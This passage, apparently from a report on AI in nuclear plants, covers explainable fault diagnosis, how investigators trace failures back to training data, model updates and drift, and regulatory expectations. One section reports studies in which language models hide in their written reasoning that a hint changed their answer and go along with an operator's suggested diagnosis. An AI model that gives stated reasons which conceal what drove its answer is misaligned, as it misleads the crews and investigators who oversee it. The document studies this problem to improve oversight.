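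Cho and Lee focus on the display rather than the model. Their display, designed for a commercial plant's control system, shows the most likely diagnosis and lets the operator open a list of alternatives with the adviser's confidence in each. A plant diagram colours the systems that contributed most. Beside it, a table marks which entry conditions of the matching procedure the plant meets, and a panel shows the time left before the reactor would trip. A warning appears if an instrument looks faulty. Operators can select any item to see the actual readings and their trends. The paper covers the design of the display and offers no evidence yet that it improves operators' decisions.

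Other researchers use explanations to question a diagnosis. In *An Approach to Establishing Operator Trust Through an Explainable Diagnostic Model*, Shin and Lee give the explanation to a second classifier, which judges whether the diagnosis should be trusted. This could help with the kinds of mistake that the second classifier was trained on, but the crew then has to consider the reliability of two trained models. *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework* (2025) applied Shapley values to signals from Purdue University's research reactor to find readings that an attacker had falsified. The falsified signals had clearly negative Shapley values, while the others had values near zero. However, according to the paper, an anomaly found by this method is not necessarily a falsified signal and needs further analysis.

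Some condition monitoring research has used data from commercial plants. Idaho National Laboratory (2024) worked with the utility PSEG Nuclear on diagnosing fouling in the waterboxes of a plant's circulating water system, and combined explanations of the diagnosis with a user interface. Maintenance is an easier place to begin because an engineer who doubts the diagnosis can usually have someone inspect the equipment.

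All of this work consists of offline demonstrations and interface designs. No test of explainable AI diagnosis with licensed reactor operators seems to have been published, and both Shin and colleagues and Cho and Lee leave user trials to future work. Researchers in other fields have already run such trials. Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025) tested heatmap explanations on air traffic control officers. In *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2026), participants diagnosed simulated spacecraft faults with an AI agent in two sessions, each with a different level of explanation. A similar experiment on a reactor simulator, with some incorrect diagnoses included, would be more informative than another measurement of accuracy.

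### Language models in the control room

A language model can write its explanation in ordinary sentences instead of scores and plots. It produces text one piece at a time by choosing among likely continuations, and nothing in that process checks whether a sentence is true. It could therefore cite step 14 of a 12-step procedure in the same confident style as a correct answer. Designers can reduce this risk by having the software retrieve relevant passages from plant documents and include them in the model's input, but the model can still misread or misquote them.

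Exams can measure how much such a model knows about reactors. Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026), in *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, tested Gemma 4, an open model with 31 billion parameters, on 14 papers of the fundamentals exam that the NRC gave to operator candidates until 2021. The pass mark is 80 per cent. Without extra training, the model answered 52 per cent of the 697 multiple-choice questions correctly and passed no paper. After training on questions from the NRC's question banks, and with access to a set of engineering handbooks, it averaged just under 80 per cent and passed eight papers.

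The result can understate or overstate what AI models can do. The model tested has 31 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and larger models may well do better. Hwang and colleagues chose it because a utility could run and inspect it on a single workstation without sending plant documents to an outside company. However, some exam questions were reworded versions of bank questions, which may have helped the model. The exam also leaves out emergency procedures and does not test the ability to read a live plant. Human candidates still had to pass a plant-specific written exam and an operating test.

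*An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes an assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that read 31 live measurements from a test rig. When the rig showed zero power despite some voltage and current, the assistant correctly attributed this to fully inserted control rods and not to a malfunction. It then recommended moving in steps of 5 per cent with 30-second pauses. An operator can confirm the rod position at a glance, but can check the length of the pauses only against a procedure or a calculation that sets it. The paper concludes that such assistants can improve operators' decisions, but a few good answers on a test rig are weak evidence for that.

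The answers can also change when the same question is asked again, because the software usually chooses among likely next words partly at random. If an AI system gives the right diagnosis nine times in ten and the same wrong one otherwise, two operators who ask it the same question will get different answers 18 per cent of the time. Engineers can turn off most of the randomness, but rewording the question slightly may still change the answer.

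Some nuclear research aims to limit what language models may do. *NuHF Claw* (2026), which presents an agent that helps operators with procedures, warns that giving an AI agent unconstrained authority to act would violate defence in depth, the principle of keeping several independent layers of protection. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)* (Boring, Spielman and colleagues) proposes a framework for evaluating language models from design through to monitoring in service, with separate methods for the system and for its users. Another approach is to examine a model's internal workings. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LoRA-Adapted Language Models for Nuclear Reactor Safety Applications* (2025) tries this on a model adapted to reactor safety, noting that earlier nuclear applications left the models as black boxes.

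### Whether the stated reasons produced the answer

Many newer language models write out their reasoning before they answer. An operator who reads "radiation in steam line B is rising, so a tube is probably leaking" will assume that the model based its diagnosis on the radiation. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes how this assumption can be wrong. Reasoning is faithful when the information in the question affects the answer through the written reasoning, and unfaithful when something in the question changes the answer directly while the written reasoning stays almost the same and never mentions it.

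*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) measured how often 12 open models acknowledged in their written reasoning that a hint had changed their answer. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a suggestion that the user favoured a certain answer. Over 41,832 runs, the rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across the models. Earlier tests cited in the paper found rates of 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, both older models.

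The exact rates are somewhat uncertain because they depend on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. In related work on the same cases, Young found that three methods of deciding this gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The questions came from general academic tests, and nobody knows how the rates would apply to plant diagnosis. But the rates differ too much between models for the measurement method to explain, so a buyer cannot assume that one model's stated reasons are as reliable as another's.

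In nearly half of the cases, models did not acknowledge hints about the user's opinion. Suppose a control room supervisor types, "We think it's the feedwater pump. Do you agree?" The adviser may agree because of the question and then list pump readings as its reasons. The crew would then mistake its own guess for a second opinion. Designers could prevent this by giving the adviser the plant data without the crew's guess. Using a keyword search, Young also found that models mentioned the hint in about 87.5 per cent of their working text but in only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. A display that shows only the final answer would therefore hide most mentions of the hint.

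*Position* (2026) describes testing a model's stated reasoning by changing the supposedly decisive factor and checking whether the model behaves as that reasoning implies. If the adviser attributes its diagnosis to high radiation, software could run the case again with normal radiation. An unchanged diagnosis would suggest that radiation was not decisive. The check works best when the diagnosis rests on one clear reason. If two signs each suffice for the diagnosis, removing only one will not change it, even if the adviser used both.

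### Reasons the crew can check

One reply is that operators do not need to know how the model works if they can check the reasons it gives. If a colleague says that a tube is leaking because radiation is rising in one steam line, the shift supervisor can check the radiation monitor without knowing how the colleague's brain works. Bye takes a similar view, and Cho and Lee's display applies it.

The reply is persuasive when the AI system acts as an adviser. The statement "Radiation in steam line B has doubled in three minutes" is true or false regardless of what happened inside the model, so it can help the crew even if the model didn't use it to reach the diagnosis. A faithful list of 391 credits would help them much less.

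A reason given for a diagnosis can be true without helping operators judge whether the diagnosis is correct. Suppose a tube leak and a stuck relief valve are equally likely, and each lowers the pressure in nine cases out of ten. A low pressure reading then does not change the probability of either fault. If high steam-line radiation appears in nine out of ten leaks but only one in twenty stuck valves, observing it raises the probability of a leak from 50 to about 95 per cent. Even a wrong diagnosis will usually fit some true readings. The display should therefore favour readings that distinguish between the most likely faults, and the crew needs time to look at them.

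Checkable reasons are less useful when the AI system controls equipment directly, because a valve may have moved before anyone can read them. They also don't help the crew predict when an AI adviser is likely to be wrong, which is part of comprehensibility. Designers can partly make up for this by testing the model thoroughly, examining its internal workings where they can, and telling operators which situations it handles badly. Checkable reasons help the license holder least. If the adviser named the wrong fault because of a quirk in its training data, an investigator could not trace the error to that quirk from the readings it displayed, even though they were true and relevant.

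## Finding and correcting the cause when a trained model fails

When a trained model gives a wrong answer, investigators may have to examine the examples it learned from, whereas they can often fix ordinary automation by correcting a part, a setting or a line of code. But if the fault lies in the equipment or software around the model, they may waste months on those examples.

### What can count as the cause

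Suppose the AI adviser reports a faulty sensor when a steam generator tube is really leaking. Several kinds of cause could explain the mistake.

| Cause | Example | Possible correction |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty or missing training data | Every leak in the training data began at full power, but this one began at 30 per cent | Add leaks at low power |
| Poorly chosen training objective | Training penalised a missed leak no more than a false alarm | Penalise missed leaks more heavily |
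| Input outside the training range | Two faults occurred together, and the model had learned only single faults | Withhold the diagnosis in such states |
| Drift in the plant or sensors | A worn pump delivers less water than the pump in the training data | Repair the pump or retrain the model |
| Error in surrounding software | A program sends the pressure in bar to a model that expects megapascals | Correct the program |
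| Use beyond the intended purpose | The crew relies on a tool that the supplier built for maintenance planning | Restrict its use, or test it for the new one |

A bad training objective is easy to overlook because the data can be accurate and the software can work correctly. Suppose a certain pattern of readings comes from a faulty sensor 95 times in 100 and from a leak the other five. A model trained to be right as often as possible will always answer "faulty sensor". It will be right 95 per cent of the time and miss every leak. To make it answer "leak", the designers would have to penalise a missed leak more than 19 times as heavily as a false alarm.

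The categories also overlap. A leak at 30 per cent power is both a case missing from the training data and an input outside the training range. The license holder could reasonably correct the failure either by adding examples or by no longer using the adviser at low power.

Even with a complete log, engineers often cannot tell which cause is the right one. They can use the exact inputs and the model's internal numbers to repeat the whole calculation that led to the wrong diagnosis. But they cannot trace that calculation to a written rule, as they could for the frozen level sensor, so they learn how the model computed its answer but not why training produced a model that computes it this way.

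### What the Tempe investigation found

A pedestrian's death in Tempe, Arizona, shows how much investigators can learn from good records. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system hit a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs how the system classified her as the car approached.

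| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
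| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The system detected the pedestrian in plenty of time but never labelled her as one. Ordinary design decisions made the wrong labels matter so much. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not tell that she was walking steadily across the road. Its designers had also not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

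When the system finally detected the emergency, it delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do to avoid reacting to false alarms. Even without the delay, it could not have reached full braking before the collision. Uber limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and let it increase by only 5 metres per second squared each second, so full braking would have taken 1.4 seconds to develop, and only 1.2 seconds remained. Uber also designed the system not to apply maximum braking if doing so would only make a collision less severe and could not prevent it.

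Two further safeguards were missing. Uber's system disabled the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, as well as the pedestrian's actions and the state's lax oversight of testing.

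Investigators could use the records to check what people said. The operator told them she had been using the system's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's log showed no interaction. The investigators depended on Uber for a playback of the sensor data, though they could check the car's movements against data from Volvo's separate control modules.

NTSB made much less progress in explaining the labels themselves. In one passage, it attributes the missing pedestrian label to a design that did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. In another, it calls object identification a challenging task for any automated driving system. Neither explanation points to particular training examples or to a flaw in the training objective.

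Uber was able to correct many faults without knowing why its software had mislabelled the pedestrian. It made the software keep an object's earlier positions when the label changed, allowed for people crossing anywhere, removed the braking delay and kept Volvo's emergency braking active. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the crash, assuming ideal sensors. Its emergency braking alone avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. Uber also reran the crash with its software from September 2018, which labelled the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. So many things had changed by then that the rerun could not show which change was decisive, or why the older version had got the labels wrong.

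An investigator of a nuclear AI system should therefore examine the surrounding design before the training data. But Uber's self-driving system had many written rules between the label its model gave an object and the decision to brake. An AI adviser that turns plant readings directly into a diagnosis has fewer such rules, so more of the cause of a failure may lie inside the model.

### From the output back to the training data

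If the surrounding design does not explain the failure, investigators need several steps beyond those for ordinary software.

Investigators begin by freezing the model: they keep an exact copy of its parameters, the software around it and the inputs it received. They also need the training data, the training program and its settings, including the random seeds. These usually belong to the supplier. Freezing ensures that later tests examine the system that failed, but it doesn't identify the cause.

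The investigators next try to reproduce the output. If the frozen copy gives the same wrong diagnosis from the same inputs, they can rule out a display fault or a one-off computer error. If it does not, the result is harder to interpret when the software's wording is partly random. If a language model gives the wrong diagnosis in one run out of 20, there is a 36 per cent chance that the error will not appear in 20 repetitions. The investigators would need 59 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

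Varying the inputs can then show which readings the diagnosis depended on. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) applies this method to language models. It measures how much a user's suggestion, a retrieved passage, a tool's result or another AI's answer influences the model, then trains the model to report that influence. For an investigator, the measurement is better evidence than the model's own account, but it shows only what this version of the model responds to, not how the model came to respond that way. Changing one reading can also create a physically impossible state, such as a falling water level with more water going in than coming out, and the model's answer in such a case may mean little.

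Investigators can next search the training data for examples that resemble the failed case, which may reveal wrong labels or a gap in the data. Resemblance is weak evidence of the cause, though, because a similar example may have had no effect on the output. Researchers have therefore developed data attribution methods, which estimate how the output would have changed if the model had been trained without a given example.

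These estimates depend heavily on what the investigator chooses to trace. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) scored such methods on how often they ranked a responsible example above one that was not responsible, so guessing would score 0.5. In one test, a method scored 0.73 when it traced the lead of the chosen answer over the alternatives, but 0.45 when it traced the wording of the whole response. Another method scored 0.79 on the whole response. An investigator who did not already know which examples were responsible could easily have picked the wrong combination of method and tracing target.

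Tracing also gets harder over a long training run. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, trained small language models on web text and arithmetic, then compared the estimated effects of removing data with the actual effects after retraining. On their scale, 1 means the estimates ranked the effects perfectly and 0 is chance. Over four stretches of 100 training steps, the estimates scored 0.86 to 0.99. Over a whole run of 30,518 steps, they scored about 0.2, which was statistically indistinguishable from chance.

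Part of the difficulty was numerical, because the quantity that the method carries backwards through training grew by 0.4 to 0.5 per cent at each step. Even at 0.4 per cent, it grows by a factor of about 10⁵³ over 30,518 steps, and the largest value a standard 32-bit floating-point number can hold is about 10³⁸. Limiting the growth kept the numbers finite but did not make the estimates accurate.

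Lee and colleagues found that patterns for families of data, such as worked examples, carried over to a second training run with different random settings, but rankings of individual blocks of text did not. An investigator could therefore more safely attribute a failure to the low-power simulations as a group than to simulation 217 in particular. Other researchers are trying to trace the training origins of individual units inside a model, which might eventually link its internal mechanisms to the data as well.

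### Testing a suspected cause by retraining

Engineers can test whether particular training examples caused an error by retraining the model without them, or with corrected versions, and checking whether the error disappears. This works when the cause is simple and concentrated in a few examples. *DATE-LM* (2025) planted false facts in the training data, for example by replacing Italy with Canada. Retraining without the ten examples that tracing had ranked highest for each subject made the model repeat the falsehood less often.

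Training is partly random, which makes it harder to find the cause of a failure. The model's starting parameter values and the order of the examples differ from run to run, so retraining can remove an error even when the data stay the same. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, measured this effect by retraining models several times on each of many subsets of the data. For a small image classifier, the variance due to random training was 3.43 times the variance due to the choice of data. For two text models, the ratios were 0.19 and 0.39.

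Their formula shows what this does to a check on a tracing method. If λ is that ratio and R is the number of retrainings for each set of data, then

measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

With one retraining per set, a perfect tracing method would have a measured correlation of only 0.48 for the image classifier, rising to 0.77 with five. For the text models, one retraining would give 0.92 and 0.85. The ratio has to be measured for each model, and a plant adviser may not resemble the text models.

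The same randomness can make training examples look responsible for a mistake when they aren't, or hide the ones that are. Suppose the adviser's mistake reappears in only half of the retrainings on the original data. A single retraining without the suspect examples then has a 50% chance of coming out right, even if those examples had nothing to do with the mistake. Five correct results in a row would happen by luck only once in 32 attempts, so they would be better evidence that the examples contributed to the mistake.

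Investigators also need a control, because removing any training data changes the mixture that remains. Lee and colleagues compared removing each family of data with removing an equal amount at random, using three runs for each. Without worked examples, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after random removal. Removing web text seemed to help, but it also raised the share of arithmetic in the remaining data from 50 to 57 per cent, which could explain the gain.

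A well-controlled retraining test can show that certain data contributed to the error under a certain training method, but not that they were the only cause, since a better objective might have prevented the error with the same data. According to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), checking a traced cause by retraining takes too much computation to be practical for large models, so researchers test their tracing methods on artificial cases with known causes. A diagnostic network with 100,000 parameters can be retrained hundreds of times, which is a good reason to prefer a small model in a plant, even if a large one is slightly more accurate.

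### Why a corrected model can fail in new places

After the engineers find the cause, they still have to remove it without breaking something else. A programmer who corrects the rule for frozen sensors can read the changed lines and follow the links to the affected tests. Retraining can change all of a model's internal numbers, including those behind answers that were already right.

Suppose a model makes 20 errors in 1,000 test cases. The supplier retrains it, which removes 15 of the errors and adds seven.

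| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old model right** | 973 | 7 | 980 |
| **Old model wrong** | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| **Total** | 988 | 12 | 1,000 |

The error rate falls from 2.0 to 1.2 per cent, but the new model fails in seven situations that the old one handled correctly, and these make up more than half of the remaining errors. The improvement could also be due to chance. If the two models were equally good, the 22 cases whose outcome changed would split at least as unevenly as 15 to 7 about 13 per cent of the time.

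The total also does not show what the errors are. The 15 corrected cases might be confusions between two harmless sensor faults, and one of the seven new errors might be a missed tube leak. The license holder therefore has to examine the changed cases one by one and reject the new model if any new error is serious. If the test set is representative, the new model probably also fails in roughly 0.7 per cent of the untested situations that the old model handled correctly, and nobody knows which ones. Operators may also have learned to trust the adviser in situations where it now fails.

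Updating a model can produce many negative flips, the term researchers use for cases that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared successive versions of openly available language models. Across five updates, average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 percentage points. Yet on one set of programming problems, the new version failed on 10 to 17 of the 43 to 125 problems the old version had solved. The models were small and fairly old, and these problems tested programming rather than plant diagnosis, but the pattern appeared in every update.

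On multiple-choice questions, the new failures tended to occur where the old model had been unsure, but this tendency was weaker on programming problems. Testing only borderline cases after an update would therefore miss some of the new failures.

Image classification offers a closer parallel to an adviser that learns additional faults. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, added new categories to a model and tested it on the old ones. In one comparison, the error rate on the old categories fell from 25.55 to 22.32 per cent. However, 6.14 per cent of the images went from right to wrong, so about 9.4 per cent must have gone from wrong to right. Their remedy trains the new model to match the old one where the old one was right, and protects the boundaries around the old categories. In a separate comparison, it reduced right-to-wrong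 changes from 9.15 to 6.02 per cent, a useful but partial improvement.

Correcting the failure outside the model is often safer. If the adviser relies on a failed radiation monitor, a conventional check can reject the reading before it reaches the model, and an engineer can work out which diagnoses the check will affect. The license holder can also stop using the adviser in the situations where it failed, or replace it with a readable model. The first two options leave the flaw in the model, so they prevent a recurrence only as long as nobody removes the check or forgets the restriction.

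### Shared models and suppliers' updates

When plants share a model, staff at each can learn from failures at the others. A situation that occurs once in 20 years at one plant will occur about once a year across 20 plants, and a finding at one applies to all of them. But a simultaneous update would also bring the seven new errors to every plant. Trying the update at one plant first limits the exposure, though the once-in-20-years situation has only about a 5 per cent chance of occurring there during a year's trial. Bye asks whether AI will bring common-cause failures that nobody is thinking about yet, and simultaneous updates could plausibly cause them.

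If each plant retrains the model on its own data, a new error is less likely to appear everywhere at once, but the plants lose much of the benefit of shared experience. A training example that caused a mistake in one plant's version may be harmless in another's, and a correction that worked at one plant needs to be tested again at the next.

An outside supplier adds a practical difficulty because it may change the model, or another part of the system, for reasons unrelated to the plant. Many language-model systems use a separate component to find relevant documents, and *RAGFlip* (2026) examines how replacing that component can make the system fail on individual questions it previously answered correctly. If a plant's adviser looks up procedures this way, its advice could get worse even though the model has not changed.

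A license holder should therefore insist on advance notice of any change and the right to test and refuse it. It needs the supplier to disclose which individual cases changed, since the supplier might otherwise report only the fall from 20 errors to 12. It also needs the old version and its training data to remain available for as long as investigators might need them. Suppliers may resist handing over training data that they regard as a trade secret, but without access the license holder cannot check the supplier's explanation.

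Keeping the old version running as a fallback has limited benefit. Sheng and Lu tried sending the riskiest 10 per cent of requests back to the old model. In one case this caught 40 per cent of the negative flips (requests that the old model got right and the new one got wrong), but it also discarded correct answers from the new model. Only one of the three cases they discuss in detail showed a clear net gain. Some of the warning signs they used to identify risky requests require access to a model's internals, which suppliers of closed models do not provide.

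### Frozen models and models that keep learning

A license holder might prefer never to change the model, because an update can go wrong in many ways and a frozen model is much easier to test and investigate. But the plant continues to change, and the relationship between the inputs and the correct answer can change after training, which engineers call concept drift. *BALLAST* (2026), a study of industrial control systems, treats pump wear as an expected condition rather than a fault. In its simulations, a computer model of the plant needed retraining once the pumps had drifted by more than about 15 per cent.

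A trained model can also fail because its sensors age. In a simulation in *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024), a trained model estimated a taxiing aircraft's position from camera images while researchers gradually added noise to the images. Eventually the aircraft ran off the runway. Comparing software versions would not have revealed the cause, because the software had not changed.

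Drift is hard to notice in time because detecting it requires knowing the right answers. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) found that leading detection methods needed a lot of manual labelling and worked only with particular kinds of model, and it proposed a method that needs less labelling. A nuclear plant has few real faults to label, so its adviser could get worse at diagnosing leaks for years without anyone noticing, because no leak had occurred to test it.

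Regular retraining keeps a model current but can teach it to treat a developing fault as normal. Suppose a model predicts the temperature of a pump bearing and raises an alarm when the real temperature is 5 °C higher than predicted. The bearing is wearing out and gets 0.5 °C hotter each week. A model that is not retrained raises the alarm after about ten weeks. If the model is retrained every week on the latest week's data, the difference never grows much larger than 0.5 °C, so the bearing fails without an alarm. Retraining too rarely also causes problems, as *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift* (2024) explains using data from ships. Accuracy also becomes unpredictable when the training data include periods both before and after a change.

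A model that learns continuously is harder to trace because the version that failed may exist for only a few minutes. To recover that version, the plant would have to save the model's state regularly, along with all the data the model learned from after each save. Hourly copies would take about 3.5 gigabytes a year for a network of 100,000 numbers, and about 1.5 terabytes a day for a language model with 31 billion.

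On present evidence, a frozen model with occasional, announced updates is a better choice for a nuclear plant than one that adapts during operation. Operators can learn how a frozen model behaves, and investigators can find the version that failed. Researchers are exploring a compromise for models of heat and water flow in reactors. As the title of *Validation-Gated Multi-Agent Governance for Online Adaptation of Thermal-Hydraulic Surrogate Models* (2026) indicates, the model adapts during operation, but its updates must pass validation. This validation can be only as good as its test cases, and just after the plant changes, the license holder may not yet have any that reflect its new condition.

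## Showing a regulator that both goals are met

A license holder that freezes its model, keeps every old version and tests each update may still not get permission to use it. The regulator's staff did not make those choices, so they must judge them from documents, tests and conversations with the people responsible. In the United States, an applicant submits a safety analysis report and must give "reasonable assurance" that the public is adequately protected. In Britain, it submits a safety case, which Guerra and Khlaaf describe as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined setting. Regulators typically grant permission in stages, from the site and design through construction and operation to decommissioning, so they can check a claim about an AI adviser on paper and again once the adviser is running.

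Neither country has a standard submission for comprehensibility or traceability. The license holder has to demonstrate both with material that serves other purposes, such as control-room validation, software records and the operator training programme.

### What three regulators would look for

The joint paper by CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC sorts AI systems by consequence and autonomy, and also covers human factors, the systems' life cycle and their documentation. Its disclaimer states that it is neither requirements nor guidance, and approval in one of the three countries does not bind the other two. But the paper is a good public indication of what reviewers will ask.

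The regulators want a thorough description of the AI system's purpose, the work it takes over, the new work it creates, and whether people can intervene. They would also look at how much operators need to know about the system, how anyone recognises that a person should step in, and how control passes to that person and back. A fault adviser has no control to hand over, but it creates new work because somebody has to notice when it is wrong.

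Training may therefore have to cover recognising an AI failure, correcting the system or taking over from it, and returning it to service. If a crew switches the system off, a procedure has to specify who decides whether it is fit to use again. The regulators also suggest keeping a minimum level of qualification for jobs that AI assists. If those qualifications lapsed, a plant would eventually have nobody able to check the AI's advice.

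The regulators want developers to specify the data early, choose measurable performance targets and consider automatic monitoring for drift after installation. They are wary of putting an existing model to a new use. For example, a plant might use a camera system to spot fires in an auxiliary building, then install it in a room with safety equipment, where conditions may differ from those it was trained on. They also favour dividing an AI system into modules with one function each, partly because this makes the root cause of a fault easier to trace. If an adviser checked its sensors in one module and diagnosed faults in another, an investigator could at least establish which module had gone wrong.

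The three regulators say that the documents should give users, developers and regulators a common understanding of why the system is safe. But they expect the causes of AI failures to be hard to determine, because nobody can currently interpret how an AI system's output relates to its inputs. If they are right, a license holder may be unable to meet the Idaho definition of traceability for the model itself. The license holder would then have to meet that definition through the equipment around the model, and would still have to understand how the model can fail.

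### Software standards that predate AI

One of the regulators' examples, an AI system in the control room that helps operators make decisions, is almost the same as the fault adviser. No specific standard covers such a system. The regulators would expect the license holder to find the standards that partly apply, identify the gaps, and propose a remedy for each. The remedy could be another AI technique or a conventional system that existing standards fully cover.

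The applicable software standard depends on what the software does. The international standard IEC 60880 covers software for Category A functions, the ones most important to safety, such as shutting down the reactor. IEC 62138 covers software for the less critical Categories B and C. The American standard IEEE 7-4.3.2 applies to computers in safety systems. Advisory software that the protection system does not depend on would probably come under IEC 62138 or none of these standards.

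IEC 60880 and IEEE 7-4.3.2 are still a useful starting point, because they include requirements for the tools that engineers use to produce software. It matters whether such a tool can introduce a fault or miss an existing one, and whether engineers can verify its output by other means. A compiler, which turns a programmer's code into machine instructions, can introduce a fault, but an engineer can compare the instructions with the code. A training program turns examples into perhaps 100,000 numbers. Engineers can test the result, but they have no code to compare the numbers with.

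The same gap affects the links from requirement to code to test. These links still work for the programs that read the adviser's sensors and draw its display. For the diagnosis, the license holder could link each requirement to a group of training examples and a set of tests, but this shows only what the designers intended the model to learn. If the adviser is built on a commercial language model, even the link to training examples may be missing. Guerra and Khlaaf point out that nuclear practice requires developers to document everything that goes into a system, whereas the data sources of commercial models are often unknown.

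License holders should also check the edition of each standard. The regulators' paper lists the 2002 edition of the NRC's guidelines on control-room displays, although the NRC had published a newer one in 2020.

Newer documents do not fill this gap. The International Electrotechnical Commission has a technical report on AI in nuclear facilities, TR 63468 (easily confused with TR 63486, on cybersecurity), but its technical reports inform engineers and set no requirements. IAEA's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* (2025) is part of a technical advice series, not the agency's safety standards. The IAEA describes the use of AI in nuclear power as still at an early stage, with pilot projects and limited deployment, so there is little operating experience to base a standard on. The three regulators thought the industry was unlikely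 to agree on its own AI standards in the near future.

### Transparency that a certifier can test

The IEEE's P7001 project is now a published standard, IEEE 7001. It keeps the working group's separate audiences and gives each a transparency scale from zero (none) to five. Each level is a pass-or-fail requirement. At the lower levels, users get documentation and training material. At higher levels, they can ask why the system has just done something and, higher still, what it would do in a hypothetical situation. Hypothetical questions give operators a way to predict an AI system's behaviour that design documents cannot provide.

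The levels for accident investigators cover what the system records, and the higher levels include its decisions and the reasons for them. Certifiers have a separate scale, based on the evidence developers give them about the design and its testing. A license holder could therefore specify a level for each audience in its contract with a supplier and reject a product that does not meet them.

This is an improvement on asking for a "transparent" system, but a high level under IEEE 7001 does not prove comprehensibility. It can show that the adviser answers when an operator asks why, but not that the answer is true or that a tired crew would understand it. A language model could pass even if its written reasoning left out what changed its answer. IEEE 7001 is also a general standard for autonomous systems, so it contains nothing about reactor crews or licensing.

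### What the NRC found in its own rules

After an executive order of 29 September 2026, the NRC began replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". NRC's *Super Intelligence* explains that both terms refer to the same technologies. Elsewhere, superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than people, but on the NRC's website the term also covers a small model that predicts pump wear.

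In June 2023 the NRC began to assess whether its rules could handle AI. It published the result in October 2024, after a review of its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to meet those regulations. According to the NRC, the framework is "generally sufficient", though clarification or guidance could help in some areas. The Southwest Research Institute, which wrote the report, found potential gaps in 71 guides, at most about one in seven. Nuclear Engineering International describes the eight categories of potential gaps.

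| Category | Potential gap |
|---|---|
| Implied manual actions | Guides assume that a person performs a task that AI could perform |
| Special computations | Too little guidance on how to judge calculations made with AI |
| Testing before operation | AI systems may need additional tests |
| Control-room habitability | If a plant ran itself, guides on air and radiation might need to focus on protecting equipment |
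| Periodic testing, monitoring and reporting | Guides assume that people do this work; this category has the most guides |
| Safety-related software | Guides are adequate but may need additions for AI |
| Radiation safety | Guides reserve tasks for certified professionals that a language model might take on |
| Training and human factors | Unclear whether training should cover functions that AI performs, and whether AI needs a switch to hand control to operators |

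Most of the regulations are flexible because they require an action without specifying that a person must take it. They also generally don't prescribe calculation methods, except for emergency core cooling and fracture toughness (a metal's resistance to cracking), where they call for physics-based models.

This list barely covers comprehensibility. The closest category is training and human factors, which Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, labels "miscellaneous". None of the eight categories specifically covers finding the cause of a failure. The review looked for places where existing text conflicts with AI or gives too little guidance, and a guide that never discusses how to investigate a trained model may contain no text for the review to flag.

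The description "generally sufficient" also fits the regulations better than the guidance. Dennis, a senior data scientist at the NRC, reports that a staff working group considered nine options. The group ranked new rulemaking among the least desirable, along with leaving everything unchanged, relying on industry AI standards and revising guides one at a time. It preferred to write new guidance in whatever form suits each subject. The original report had recommended guidance on data quality, rare events, fail-safe design and testing of AI predictions. Dennis concedes that without guidance, applicants and reviewers both have difficulty telling whether an application is complete. He suggests that they meet before the application is submitted and share drafts.

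These sources agree partly because of overlapping authorship. Dennis was a principal author of the three regulators' paper, and he is also the official who describes the regulations as "fairly flexible enough" for AI in Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025). He may still be right, but the sources should not count as three independent findings.

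The NRC's plans are still changing. FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* reports that the agency published an AI strategic plan in September 2025 and was preparing another a year later. Caroline Carusone, its chief AI officer, said that for an applicant's AI, the agency needs to understand "what it does, what evidence it supports and how it could fail". She said this in a speech, which does not set acceptance criteria, but it is close to what the Idaho group wants operators and investigators to know.

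Part 53 should help with the human side. The version the NRC proposed in 2024 required applicants to submit a concept of operations, which sets out who does what, and an analysis of how they had divided functions between people and machines. Neither requirement is specific to AI, but a reviewer could use both to check early whether the applicant had planned for the crew to supervise an AI adviser.

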